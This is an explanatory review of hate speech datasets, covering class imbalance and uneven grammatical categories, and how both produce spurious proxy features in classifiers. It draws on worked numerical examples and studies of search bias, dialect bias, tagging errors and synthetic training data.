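# Uneven linguistic categories in hate speech training data and the false signals classifiers learn from them

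## Hate speech data, classifiers and the kinds of imbalance

Hate speech detection automatically sorts written messages by whether they attack people for belonging to a group. Social media companies use it to remove posts or queue them for human moderators, and researchers use it to estimate how much hatred circulates online. Most detection systems are classifiers, programs that take in a text and return a label, or a score that becomes a label once it passes a threshold. Developers usually train a classifier on posts that people have already labelled hateful or non-hateful, and the classifier learns to give weight to features that distinguish the two groups. These features include slurs and threats, but sometimes also features with no obvious connection to hatred, such as plural nouns or verbs with a particle, like "take off".

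A linguistic category is a class of expressions grouped by form or function, such as plural nouns. A dataset has a category-level imbalance when a category occurs at different rates in hateful and non-hateful posts. A classifier trained on such a dataset can use the category as a proxy, meaning a feature that stands in for the property the developers wanted to detect. Category-level imbalance is different from class imbalance, in which a dataset has more posts of one label than of the other, and the usual remedies for class imbalance do not correct it.

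### Labels and the definitions behind them

To make a labelled dataset, researchers pick a source, select some of its posts, write guidelines and have people judge each post, usually keeping the label most of them chose. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveys 135 such datasets. Seventy drew on Twitter (now X), and 73 used keyword searches to find posts, so the vocabulary of many datasets partly reflects the search terms. The simplest datasets label posts as hateful or not, while others add more classes or a hierarchy of subtypes. The datasets also differ in how they define hate speech. Of the 135, 41 had their own definition, 71 borrowed one and 23 gave none.

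*Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (de Gibert, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses one of the stricter definitions. The researchers labelled about 10,000 sentences from the forum, Stormfront, and counted a sentence as hateful only if it was a deliberate attack, aimed at a specific group, and motivated by aspects of that group's identity. A forum member's sentence professing a long-standing hatred of a named Black comedian did not count, because the target was one man, even though his skin colour was very likely the reason. A pejorative word for gay men was not enough to make a sentence hateful unless the sentence was also an attack.

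Hate speech shares much of its vocabulary with several related categories. Offensive language covers rudeness and profanity in general, and *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) treats hate speech as a subset of it. A personal attack targets an individual, not necessarily because of a group identity, and cyberbullying repeatedly targets someone who cannot fight back. Many commercial moderation tools aim to detect toxicity, which includes any comment rude enough to drive people out of a discussion.

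The balance of classes in a hate speech dataset depends on how researchers define them. Thomas Davidson and colleagues released a set of labelled tweets with *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017). They separated hate speech from merely offensive language because people often use highly offensive terms without expressing hatred of a group. In *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi used 24,783 of these tweets, of which 5.77% were labelled hate speech, 77.43% offensive and 16.80% neither. Following other recent work, they merged hate speech and offensive language into a single hateful class, which then made up 83.20% of the tweets. This also moved any construction common in ordinary swearing into the hateful class.

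Definitions also differ in subtler ways. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks published definitions into 14 elements, such as the target of the hatred and its possible consequences. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) compares the definitions of four datasets. One leaves out attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual, while another covers any innate characteristic, actual or perceived. The paper also tests whether models that accept written instructions agree more with a dataset's labels when given its definition. Adding the definition changed up to 28% of a model's predictions, but across 28 comparisons, agreement improved significantly in eight and fell significantly in eight. One reading is that the labels reflect much besides the stated definition, including the annotators' habits. Annotators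 also often disagree with one another. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 for hatefulness, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

### Training and scoring

A simple classifier, such as logistic regression, gives a numerical weight to every feature, such as a word, a pair of words or possibly a construction. It adds up the weights of the features present in a post and converts the total into a probability that the post is hateful. During training, the program repeatedly compares these probabilities with the annotators' labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Transformer models such as BERT, and later large language models, build their own features from sequences of word fragments, but developers can fine-tune them on labelled posts in the same way. Large language models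 can also classify posts from a written prompt, without any labelled training posts.

Developers then score the classifier on labelled posts that they held back from training. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-hateful posts that it flags. There is a trade-off between precision and recall, which appeared in the results of two OpenAI models in the trial by Paschalides and colleagues. On posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated network, GPT-5.6 Luna had 94% recall but only 49% precision, while GPT-6 Sol had 78% recall and 64% precision.

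The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and non-hateful classes, weighted equally. Researchers prefer it to accuracy because a classifier can achieve high accuracy by ignoring the rarer class. Nge, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models*, trained a simple word-weighting classifier on the Stormfront sentences and got 89.7% accuracy. About 89% of the sentences are non-hateful, so a program that never flagged anything would be nearly as accurate. The classifier's macro-F1 was 0.558. The best model in the comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had only slightly higher accuracy, 93.2%, but a macro-F1 of 0.815.

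Precision also depends on how common hate speech is. If a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others, 84% of its flags are right on a dataset that is 40% hateful. On a stream of posts that is 0.7% hateful, only about 5% are right, although its recall and false positive rate are the same. The 0.7% figure is realistic, because *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that average hateful share across samples covering eight languages and four countries. Annotators labeled 240,000 tweets, sampled at random from one day in September 2022.

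They then tested the classifiers and language models available at the time. Average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Precision fell partly because hateful tweets are rare in a random sample, so false positives make up more of what a classifier flags. It also fell partly because the models confused offensive tweets with hateful ones. On average across the samples, 32.3% of the fifty tweets that the best model scored highest were offensive but not hateful. Newer models still make this mistake. In the 2026 trial, GPT-6 Sol labelled 42% of merely offensive posts as hate.

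### Who pays for the errors

A false positive often silences a member of the group that the rule exists to protect. In *Slurs in Positive Context* (June 2026), Meta conceded that it had wrongly removed five posts in which people used slurs for themselves or in a positive context. One showed a drag performer in Greece, and another told the story of a 19th-century Dalit revolutionary in India. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, dealt with a similar error in *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, about a Brazilian carousel of images. It repeated its earlier judgment that over-moderation of persecuted minorities is "a serious and widespread threat" to their freedom of expression. Meta's account does not separate decisions made by software from those made by human reviewers, so these cases are evidence of whom wrongful removals harm, but not of how often classifiers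 err. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) partly blames the assumption that everybody in a marginalised community reads a reclaimed slur the same way.

When a classifier misses a hateful post, the people it targets remain exposed. *A Survey of Online Hate Speech through the Causal Lens* (2021) describes work by Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz that linked anti-refugee content on Facebook to hate crimes in German municipalities, after controlling for other differences between the places. That research covers exposure to hostile content in general rather than classifier errors, but it is a reason to treat a missed post as more serious than an insult left online.

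Moderation systems differ widely in the balance between flagging harmless text and missing harmful text. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. On a set of long, explicit comments, Google's service flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones and missed 1.8% of the harmful ones. On machine-generated texts with veiled hostility, Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw, flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones and missed 75.4% of the harmful ones. Both errors can affect the same people, as when the services missed veiled hatred of LGBTQIA+ people and also flagged too much harmless text about them.

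### Three ways for a dataset to be uneven

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 posts, of which annotators have labelled 4,000 hateful and 6,000 non-hateful. A certain construction occurs in 240 of the hateful posts and 120 of the non-hateful ones, once in each. (The corpus is invented, and so is every number in it.)

Its class imbalance is the gap between 6,000 and 4,000. In *A Study of the Class Imbalance Problem in Abusive Language Detection*, Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2024) measure this as the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, an imbalance ratio that here is 1.5. The ratio tends to be higher in real datasets, and ranged from 6.5 to 20.3 in the eight they studied. In *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers*, Chapagain et al. (2025) trained on MetaHate, which merges 36 datasets and has about 1.2 million comments, 20.64% of them labelled as hate. That is still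 some thirty times the hateful share in the random tweets of 2022, because dataset makers search for hateful posts.

The construction occurs in 6% of hateful posts (240 of 4,000) and 2% of non-hateful posts (120 of 6,000), and this difference in rates is the category-level imbalance. Class imbalance does not imply such a difference. If the construction had occurred in 360 non-hateful posts, its rate would have been 6% in both classes, and its presence would have carried no information about the label, even though most of the posts containing it would have been non-hateful.

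Individual expressions can also occur in only one class. A construction is a family of expressions ("take off", "give up", "throw out"), and the family's rates don't show how each expression is distributed. Suppose six expressions make up the 360 occurrences. In one version of the corpus, all six appear in both classes. In another, three account for all 240 hateful occurrences and the other three for all 120 non-hateful ones. The rates are 6% and 2% in both versions, but expression overlap, the share of a category's occurrences that belong to expressions found in both classes, is 100% in the first and zero in the second. With zero overlap, a classifier can label all these posts correctly by memorising six strings of words, without using the grammatical category. Rarity alone can lower overlap, since an expression that occurs once in the whole dataset can only be in one class.

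### Four measures and what balancing does to them

The likelihood ratio is a feature's rate in hateful posts divided by its rate in non-hateful posts, here 6% over 2%, or 3. A ratio of 1 means no category-level imbalance. The hateful share is the proportion of a feature's occurrences that fall in hateful posts, here 240 of 360, or 67%.

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often a feature and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

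$$\text{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{feature and hateful})}{P(\text{feature}) \times P(\text{hateful})}$$

The construction occurs in 3.6% of posts and the hateful label in 40%, so if the two were independent, they would occur together in 1.44% of posts. They occur together in 2.4%, which is 1.67 times as often. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is about 0.74 bits, and it would be zero under independence.

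These measures are closely related to the scores for classifiers. Imagine a crude rule that flags every post containing the construction. Its recall is the rate in hateful posts, 6%. Its false positive rate is the rate in non-hateful posts, 2%, and its precision is the hateful share, 67%. What holds for precision therefore holds for the hateful share, and it shifts with the mix of classes even when nothing about the construction changes. In terms of odds:

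$$\text{odds that a post with the feature is hateful} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \frac{\text{hateful posts}}{\text{non-hateful posts}}$$

Class imbalance affects only the fraction on the right, and category-level imbalance affects only the likelihood ratio. *Change is Hard* (2023), a general study of how models fail on parts of their data, separates them the same way. Class imbalance biases a "class term" in the model's predictions, while a lopsided or misleading attribute biases an "attribute term".

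The standard way to balance the classes is random undersampling, which deletes non-hateful posts at random until 4,000 are left. This removes a third of the non-hateful posts and, on average, a third of those with the construction, leaving about 80 of the latter (chance would typically move this by five or so). The table also shows the construction in a stream with the same hateful share as the random tweets, assuming the construction's rates carry over.

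| | As collected | Non-hateful posts cut to 4,000 | 10,000 posts, 0.7% hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful / non-hateful posts | 4,000 / 6,000 | 4,000 / 4,000 | 70 / 9,930 |
| Of which with the construction | 240 / 120 | 240 / 80 | about 4 / 199 |
| Rate per class | 6% / 2% | 6% / 2% | 6% / 2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hateful share | 67% | 75% | 2% |
| PMI with the hateful label | 0.74 bits | 0.58 bits | 1.56 bits |

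Balancing the classes leaves the likelihood ratio at 3, so the construction separates them exactly as well as before. Someone judging by the hateful share, which rises from 67% to 75%, would wrongly conclude that balancing had made matters worse, and someone judging by PMI would wrongly conclude that it had helped. Duplicating hateful posts at random or giving them more weight during training also leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged, because both multiply the numerator and denominator of the construction's rate among hateful posts by the same factor.

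De Gibert and colleagues balanced their Stormfront data by randomly sampling as many non-hateful sentences as there were hateful ones, so that always guessing one label would be right half the time. A simple classifier that used only word counts still reached 74% accuracy. Because the classes were the same size, it could only have done so by using words that were more common in one class than in the other. Many of those words were valid evidence for the label, but the classifier also wrongly flagged a sentence that only reported a crime and mentioned the race of the people involved.

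Outside hate speech, *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) tests misleading features on datasets that include MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs whose classes are equal from the start. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) contrasts trimming whole classes with trimming groups, which are combinations of a label and a feature. Trimming groups, unlike trimming classes, breaks the link between feature and label. In the invented corpus, that would mean keeping only about 77 of the 240 hateful posts with the construction, which would lower the hateful rate to 2%.

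### Studies of class imbalance in abusive language data

Most research on imbalance in this field has focused on imbalance between classes. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on eight datasets, with and without a range of common remedies, and found only small gains. Average macro-F1 was 74.0 with no remedy, 74.6 with random duplication of the rarer classes, 74.2 with random deletion from the larger ones, and 74.5 with focal loss, a modified training objective that gives more weight to posts the model gets wrong. No method performed best on most of the datasets.

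Fully balancing the classes seldom worked best. Duplicating too many examples made the model memorise the copies, and deleting too many lost information. The suggested starting point is about half the original imbalance ratio, with tuning from there. Nge and colleagues combined synthetic examples of the rarer class with class weights, on both older and newer models, and found no consistent benefit. On a corpus of implicit hate speech, macro-F1 fell from 0.444 to 0.369 for DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, and rose from 0.483 to 0.566 for gpt-oss-20b.

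Studies like these can show whether a remedy helps with the rarer class, but they can tell us little about whether it stops a classifier from using a construction as a proxy. The test posts normally come from the same source as the training posts, so the construction is just as uneven in them, and relying on it raises the classifier's score.

### Posts, occurrences or distinct expressions

All these measures depend on the unit counted. The Stormfront data has 7.6 non-hateful sentences for every hateful one, but the ratio is 5.8 for words and 3.2 for distinct words. Hateful sentences average about 20 words and non-hateful ones about 15, so a construction equally common per word in both would still occur about a third more often per hateful sentence. An analyst could mistake this effect of length for a grammatical preference.

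If the hateful posts in the invented corpus average 30 words and the non-hateful posts 20, each class contains 120,000 words. The construction then occurs twice per thousand words in hateful posts and once per thousand in non-hateful ones, so the likelihood ratio drops from 3 to 2. Counting distinct expressions can reverse the comparison. If the 240 hateful occurrences repeat ten expressions and the 120 non-hateful ones are spread over thirty, the construction is more varied in non-hateful posts even though it is more frequent in hateful ones.

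De Gibert and colleagues scored each word by its PMI with the hateful label minus its PMI with the non-hateful label, which simplifies to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. "Scum" and "filthy" scored near the top, and "thread" and "week" near the bottom. Seven of the fifteen highest-scoring words have the same score, 5.05, probably because they share the same small counts. Significance tests can check whether a ratio based on so few occurrences could be due to chance. When they scored pairs of words, "white power" came out among the least hateful. Stormfront members use the phrase to name their own politics, mostly in sentences that attack nobody, so the score correctly measures how the phrase relates to the labels on that forum but would be a poor guide to the phrase almost anywhere else.

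## Why some constructions occur more often in hateful text

A construction can have a likelihood ratio of 3 for several reasons. People may use it more often when they write hatefully. The search that found the hateful posts may have favoured posts containing it, annotators may have been more likely to label those posts hateful, or the software that counted it may have missed more cases in one class than in the other. Developers need to know the cause because collecting new posts can correct a skewed sample, but biased labels require new annotation and counting errors require changes to the software.

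### The grammar of "us" and "them"

Hate speech targets groups, and English refers to groups with plural nouns, "they" and "them", and words such as "all" and "many". *'The Enemy Among Us'* (Alorainy, Burnap and colleagues, 2018) combines the idea of othering, which means using language to divide people into an in-group and an out-group, with intergroup threat theory, which holds that prejudice grows out of perceived threats to a group's values or to its interests, such as jobs and housing. People who feel threatened write about protecting "us" and removing "them". "Send them home" contains no hateful word and relies largely on the pronoun to mark its targets as outsiders.

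The researchers turned this into features for a classifier, such as pronouns from both sides in one post ("we" with "them") and verbs paired with pronouns ("protect us"). F1 scores were higher than those of earlier methods by 8% for religious hatred, 11% each for disability and race, and 4% for sexual orientation. These results fit the theory, but the method also changed how the classifier represented whole posts, so the pronouns may explain only part of the improvement.

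*Hate Lingo* (ElSherief, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) is the best source for actual rates. It compares generalised hate, aimed at a whole group, with directed hate, aimed at one person, and with 85,000 random English tweets. In generalised hate, "they" words had a mean score of 1.4 on a standard word-counting program, and "we" words 0.5. This compares two pronouns within one class, so it isn't a likelihood ratio. The figures for quantity words, such as "million", "several" and "many", do compare classes. Quantity made up 4.2% of the concepts that another program recognised in generalised hate, 2.6% in random tweets and 2.5% in directed hate. The rate in generalised hate was therefore about 1.6 times the rate in random tweets, while directed hate showed no excess. This is consistent with the excess coming from generalising, since an insult to one person doesn't need words like "many". A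 dataset made up mostly of personal attacks might therefore show no imbalance in quantity words.

Grammar also varies with the type of hatred. Alorainy and colleagues summarise a grammatical study of racist and sexist tweets, which found that the sexist ones were more interactive and expressed more attitude. Changing the proportions of racist and sexist tweets in a dataset would therefore change how often some constructions occur in its hateful class.

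For the master's thesis *How Differently Do People Hate?*, Zhang used a part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word as a plural noun, a pronoun and so on, to compare hateful and average Reddit comments from the forums of six countries. Plural nouns were more frequent in hateful comments by 22% in India, 15% in New Zealand, 12% in Australia and 1% in the United Kingdom, but less frequent by 26% in Singapore and 48% in South Africa.

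Zhang describes these figures as changes in each tag's share of all tags, but they can't all be, because shares add up to 100% and nearly every tag fell in the South African data, most of them by about half or more. The most likely explanation is that the hateful comments were shorter, which lowered all the counts together. Comparing plural nouns with singular nouns avoids this problem, because an error common to both cancels out. In South Africa, for instance, singular nouns fell by 54%, more than plurals did. Relative to singulars, plurals rose by 7% to 12% in five of the six countries and fell by 10% in Singapore. The effect is small but fairly consistent, and it is in the direction we would expect from othering. "All the" and similar phrases also rose relative to other determiners in the same five countries, although they appeared at most about once in twenty comments.

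Verb particles were 13% to 38% more common in hateful text in four countries and much less common in Singapore and South Africa. There is no obvious reason why othering would increase their use, but swearing would, because "piss off" and "shut up" are verb-particle constructions. Counts of the construction therefore include some insults.

### How researchers find hateful posts

Searching for hateful posts can bring in many posts on one topic, and the topic's words then become associated with abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined six datasets, including a widely used set of 16,165 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy collected with 17 search terms. Many of the tweets discussed whether women should be football commentators, and many of these tweets were sexist. As a result, "commentator" had the strongest association with the abusive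 label, measured by pointwise mutual information, and "football", "announcer" and "sport" were also in the top ten. In a Twitter dataset much closer to a random sample, the top ten words were all obscenities, slurs or insults.

Wiegand and colleagues then trained a classifier on the Waseem and Hovy data and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but a manual check found that at most about 5% were, so its false positive rate on these tweets was at least 68%.

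The other datasets built from targeted searches had similar problems. In one, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts, and "Hollywood" was among the most predictive words. In another, common Arabic personal names correlated strongly with abuse. The topic of a post affects its grammar as well as its vocabulary. An argument over whether women should do a job will contain many plurals and modal verbs such as "should", whichever side the writer takes. If the search mostly finds the sexist side, those forms will look like signs of sexism.

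Prolific authors have the same effect. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy data, and a single account wrote 99% of the racist ones. Any habit of that one writer, such as a favourite way of starting a sentence, becomes associated with the racist label. The writer's style may also have affected the results on othering, because ElSherief and colleagues added 1,651 tweets from this dataset, all about religion, to their own. Their counts imply that these tweets make up more than half of the generalised hate, so some of the excess of "they" and of quantity words may come from that one person.

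The Stormfront sentences don't have this problem, because no account contributed notably more than any other, as de Gibert and colleagues report. But hateful sentences were more common in the forum's sections on news and politics, and non-hateful ones in its sections on homeschooling, gatherings and youth issues. Constructions typical of commenting on the news would therefore look hateful in this data, and those typical of arranging to meet would look harmless.

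Researchers sometimes filter for a particular construction when they build a dataset. To make sure that directed hate attacked somebody, ElSherief and colleagues kept only tweets that mentioned another account and contained "you", "your" or a variant. These tweets make up 97% of their directed hate data, so its high rate of second-person pronouns comes from the filter.

In *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025) studied a dataset whose makers had searched for one sentence pattern, an identity group as the subject of a negative verb ("Muslims bungle everything..."). They trained three simple classifiers on it and tested them on a Twitter dataset of implicit hate with more varied grammar. Macro-F1 fell from 74.3 to 53.2 for the first classifier, from 70.6 to 51.3 for the second and from 73.6 to 58.6 for the third. Different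 target groups explained only part of the drop. When the hateful test posts were restricted to groups in the training data, the scores rose only to 58.3, 52.4 and 65.3. Different annotators and guidelines may explain some of the rest.

Unlike in the football case, the search used the same sentence pattern to find both hateful and non-hateful posts, so the pattern's likelihood ratio within the dataset is 1. The classifiers failed because they were trained on too few other grammatical patterns, and no measure of category-level imbalance would have detected this problem. Every post in the dataset has the pattern and 57% are hateful, so merging it with a large set of mostly harmless posts without the pattern would create an imbalance and make the pattern a sign of hate.

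### Dialect and the people who label it

African American English is a variety of English with its own vocabulary, pronunciation and grammar, which many but not all Black Americans use. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets. They then ran the classifiers on two large collections of other tweets, one from users who wrote mostly in language associated with Black neighbourhoods and one from users who wrote mostly in language associated with white neighbourhoods. A model built from census data and tweet locations was used to identify these associations.

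In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers gave a negative label significantly more often to the Black-aligned tweets. The gaps were widest for the classifier trained on the 2017 tweets that Davidson had released with an earlier paper. It labeled 4.9% of Black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 17.3% as offensive, compared with 1.9% and 6.5% of white-aligned tweets. The racism label in the Waseem and Hovy data was the only one applied significantly more often to white-aligned tweets, and the classifier gave it to fewer than 1% of tweets in either collection.

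Nobody had labelled the tweets in the two collections by hand, so these are flagging rates, not false positive rates. Vocabulary accounts for some of the gap. One variant of a racial slur, which Black speakers often use among themselves, appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. But when the researchers compared only tweets containing the same keyword, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear. They had also expected white-aligned tweets to contain more racist language, if anything, because African Americans are so often its targets.

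This bias could have entered the training data through the search or the labels. The 2017 dataset came from a search for terms in Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate terms, and such a search will also pick up friendly uses of reclaimed words. Annotators may then mislabel the results. Parent and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and others in which annotators were biased towards judging African American English as hate speech, and another study in which annotators, especially untrained ones, confused casual profanity with hate. Either way, features of the dialect that have nothing to do with hatred, such as leaving out "is" in "she working", become more common in the hateful class.

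Better annotators alone may not prevent racial bias in classifiers. For one of the five datasets, Waseem had feminist and anti-racist activists label tweets from the original search, some of which had been labeled before. A classifier trained on their labels still marked 2.3% of Black-aligned tweets as sexist, compared with 1.2% of white-aligned ones. This suggests the search contributed to the disparity, but doesn't rule out bias among the activists.

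### Errors in counting

Analysts who measure a construction rely on software to find it, and the software can miss more cases in one class than in the other. If false alarms are negligible,

$$\text{measured ratio} = \text{true ratio} \times \frac{\text{share of cases found in hateful posts}}{\text{share of cases found in non-hateful posts}}$$

Suppose a construction is equally common in both classes, but a tagger finds 60% of the hateful cases and 90% of the non-hateful ones. The measured likelihood ratio is then 0.67, so the construction looks like a sign that a post is not hateful. Hateful posts could easily be harder to tag because, as ElSherief and colleagues point out, people misspell and abbreviate words to get past filters. Checking the tagger by hand on a sample from each class would reveal this gap, but a single overall accuracy figure would not.

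Zhang's thesis contains a clear example of a false difference. In the Australian data, the tagger found 0.0003 possessive endings (as in "John's") per hateful comment, or at most two in the whole hateful corpus of 7,110 comments. People use possessives far more often than this, and the same tagger found more than two plural nouns per comment, so an earlier processing step most likely removed or garbled the apostrophes. Those two cases still produced a 120% rise over average comments, which Zhang interprets as more talk of possession. The same calculation for India gave a rise of 486%.

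The drop in plurals in Singapore could be a related error. Colloquial Singaporean English often leaves off the plural "-s", as the thesis mentions. If hateful comments are more colloquial than average ones, a tagger that looks for the ending will miss more of their plurals.

Word lists also match non-hateful text. Hatebase contained the word "pancake", and ElSherief and colleagues needed five rounds of inspection to remove terms like it. In the Stormfront data, de Gibert and colleagues found that 9.28% of the distinct words in hateful sentences were on the Hatebase list, compared with 6.57% in non-hateful sentences, a surprisingly small difference for a list of hate terms. Because the non-hateful sentences have a much larger vocabulary, they contain more than twice as many distinct listed words, roughly 860 compared with 385.

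Language detectors can also distort a dataset before anyone labels it. Many researchers, including de Gibert and colleagues, use them to remove posts that aren't in English. Davidson and colleagues cite evidence that widely used detectors are more likely to mistake African American English for another language. On a platform where many people write in the dialect, this step would remove some of their posts, probably including many of the harmless ones that are most useful for training a classifier.

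### Posts written by machines

Dataset makers increasingly use language models to write some of their training posts, usually because real hateful posts are scarce. This can create an imbalance without any human writer or annotator being involved, most simply when only the hateful class gets synthetic posts. In *ToxiLab* (2024), for example, models generate harmful posts, which the researchers add to the human-written training data. The paper also describes the output of open models as often repetitive or formulaic. Thankom Koshy, Ahmed and colleagues added generated hateful tweets to 6,499 real tweets about the 2024 US election, and the best classifier's F1 score for hate rose from 0.67 to 0.88. A gain like this could mean that the classifier had learned rarer forms of hatred or, if the test included machine-written posts, that it had learned to recognise machine-written text. Only a test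 on purely human-written posts can distinguish these explanations.

Language models' paraphrases have a recognisable style. Casula et al. (2024), in *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, gave two annotators 500 texts, some written by people and some paraphrased from human-written texts by language models. The annotators told them apart with 87% to 92% accuracy, depending on the model. One abusive demand to "please stop" was paraphrased as "Kindly halt this conduct", followed by a string of abstract nouns.

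*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that when three models edited people's essays, they cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and determiners by 25% to 50%, and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%. If half the posts in a hateful class were synthetic, and these were as long as the human posts but had half as many pronouns, the class's pronoun rate would fall by a quarter. The likelihood ratio for pronouns would then be 0.75 even if people used them equally often in both classes. This would counteract the excess of "they" that othering produces.

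No general correction is possible, however, because the direction of the difference between machine and human text varies. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, cites several studies in which machine text contained more determiners than human text, and one that found no difference in part-of-speech patterns. Essays also differ greatly from abusive posts. Anyone who uses synthetic posts would have to measure these patterns for the particular model and prompt.

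Generating both classes doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight models write short monologues in which 2,285 characters expressed positive or negative views of 34 identity groups. Six automated judges voted on each of the 791,283 usable texts, and 13.9% received the four votes needed to count as hateful. The share ranged from 3.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 18.7% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, both older models.

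A model's style therefore carries information about the label. A phrase that appeared in all of GPT-4o-mini's texts and in no other model's would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.23, and the equivalent for Llama would be about 1.4. The team removed obvious traces such as stage directions, then balanced hateful and non-hateful texts within each identity group but not within each model, so these ratios should have stayed roughly the same. A small classifier trained on the balanced texts still averaged an F1 score of 77.5% on four outside benchmarks, so it must have learned a good deal besides the models' styles.

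Synthetic data can distort the frequency of individual expressions as well as whole categories. In *So let's replace this phrase with insult...* (2025), one model used a single swear word more than 15,000 times, over twice the count of the most common toxic term in the human data. A category containing that word would look frequent but consist largely of one expression.

Generating synthetic posts can also remove an imbalance. The posts in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) use "are terrorists" and similar phrases equally often for every target, protected or not, so the phrase alone does not indicate whether the target is a protected group. Training on these posts improved performance on unfamiliar expressions without reducing it on familiar data. The same approach could control how often a grammatical category appears, if researchers identified the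 category beforehand.

### Which differences should persist on a new platform

An imbalance can reappear in a second dataset without being real, because datasets share faults. Both may have been collected with the same search terms, annotators with the same prejudices will mark the same dialect as hateful, and a tagger will repeat its mistakes in both. A better test is to sample random posts from a new platform, cap the number from any one author, have people who know the local dialects label them, and check the tagger's output by hand in each class.

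Differences that come from generalising about groups should pass this test, as long as the definition of hate speech still requires a group as the target. They will probably be modest, closer to the ratio of 1.6 for quantity words or the 7% to 12% for plurals than to a ratio of 3. They should also shrink where harmless posts discuss groups, as on a forum about immigration policy, where hateful and harmless posts alike use "they".

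Football vocabulary should not predict abuse in other datasets, and Wiegand and colleagues' cross-tests support this. A classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets had an F1 score of 80.5 on that dataset but no more than 61.7 on any of the other five. One trained on Wikipedia comments, which were sampled more nearly at random, scored 88.2 on its own dataset and 85.8 on tweets from a similarly broad sample. Those two broader datasets contain a lot of explicit abuse, so the comparison is mostly evidence that swear words predict abuse across datasets, and weaker evidence about grammar.

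Careful labeling should remove much of the apparent link between African American English and hatefulness. But a classifier that has already learned the link will keep flagging the dialect, and will do the most damage on platforms where many people write in it. A classifier that treats a text generator's habits as a sign of hate will flag large numbers of harmless posts on platforms where machines write many of the posts, because most posts are harmless whoever writes them. Those habits should not matter on platforms where people write the posts.

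The main obstacle to running the test is the amount of labelling it requires. If a construction occurs in 6% of hateful posts, finding thirty examples takes about 500 hateful posts. In random samples of tweets, 0.7% are hateful, so finding 500 means labelling some 71,000.

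## When a correlation between grammar and label is spurious

Researchers call a correlation spurious when they think a classifier shouldn't use it, but they disagree about which correlations those are. The term has a fixed meaning in statistics, where two things are spuriously correlated if neither causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third factor. Machine learning researchers seldom use the term that way. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. The most common complaint, in 44% of the papers, was that a correlation fails on new data. Papers also objected that the correlation was irrelevant to the task (36%), harmful (28%) or not something a person would rely on (18%), and some made more than one of these complaints.

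An uneven construction can fail one of these standards and pass another. Six cases show the differences: plural endings, the phrase "all the", negation, writing in capitals, slurs, and generic claims, which are statements about a whole group without a number, such as "immigrants are lazy".

### The competency argument

The broadest definition comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They start from the premise that understanding language means combining many pieces of meaning, each of which on its own reveals little about the whole. A model that predicts a label from one piece has therefore learned something other than how the pieces combine, such as the habits of the people who made the dataset. They conclude that in a language understanding task, every correlation between a simple feature and a label is spurious. For a task with two labels, they write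 the ideal as

$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$$

for every feature $x_i$. Of all the examples that contain a given word, half should have one label and half the other.

Their main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. In a random sample of real reviews, most that contain "amazing" will be positive. Gardner and colleagues attribute this to how often reviewers use the word as praise. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and would not judge a review by that word alone.

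They also model how such correlations get into a dataset. In the model, a person draws examples from a pool that meets the condition. When an example has the feature but not the label the person associates with it, the person discards the example with probability $r$ and draws another. Among the examples that contain the feature, the share with the favoured label then becomes $1/(2-r)$. In the invented corpus used earlier, 75% of the posts with a construction were hateful once the classes were balanced. That corresponds to an $r$ of two thirds, as if the dataset's makers had discarded two of every three harmless posts with the construction. Collecting more posts in the same way would leave the share at 75%.

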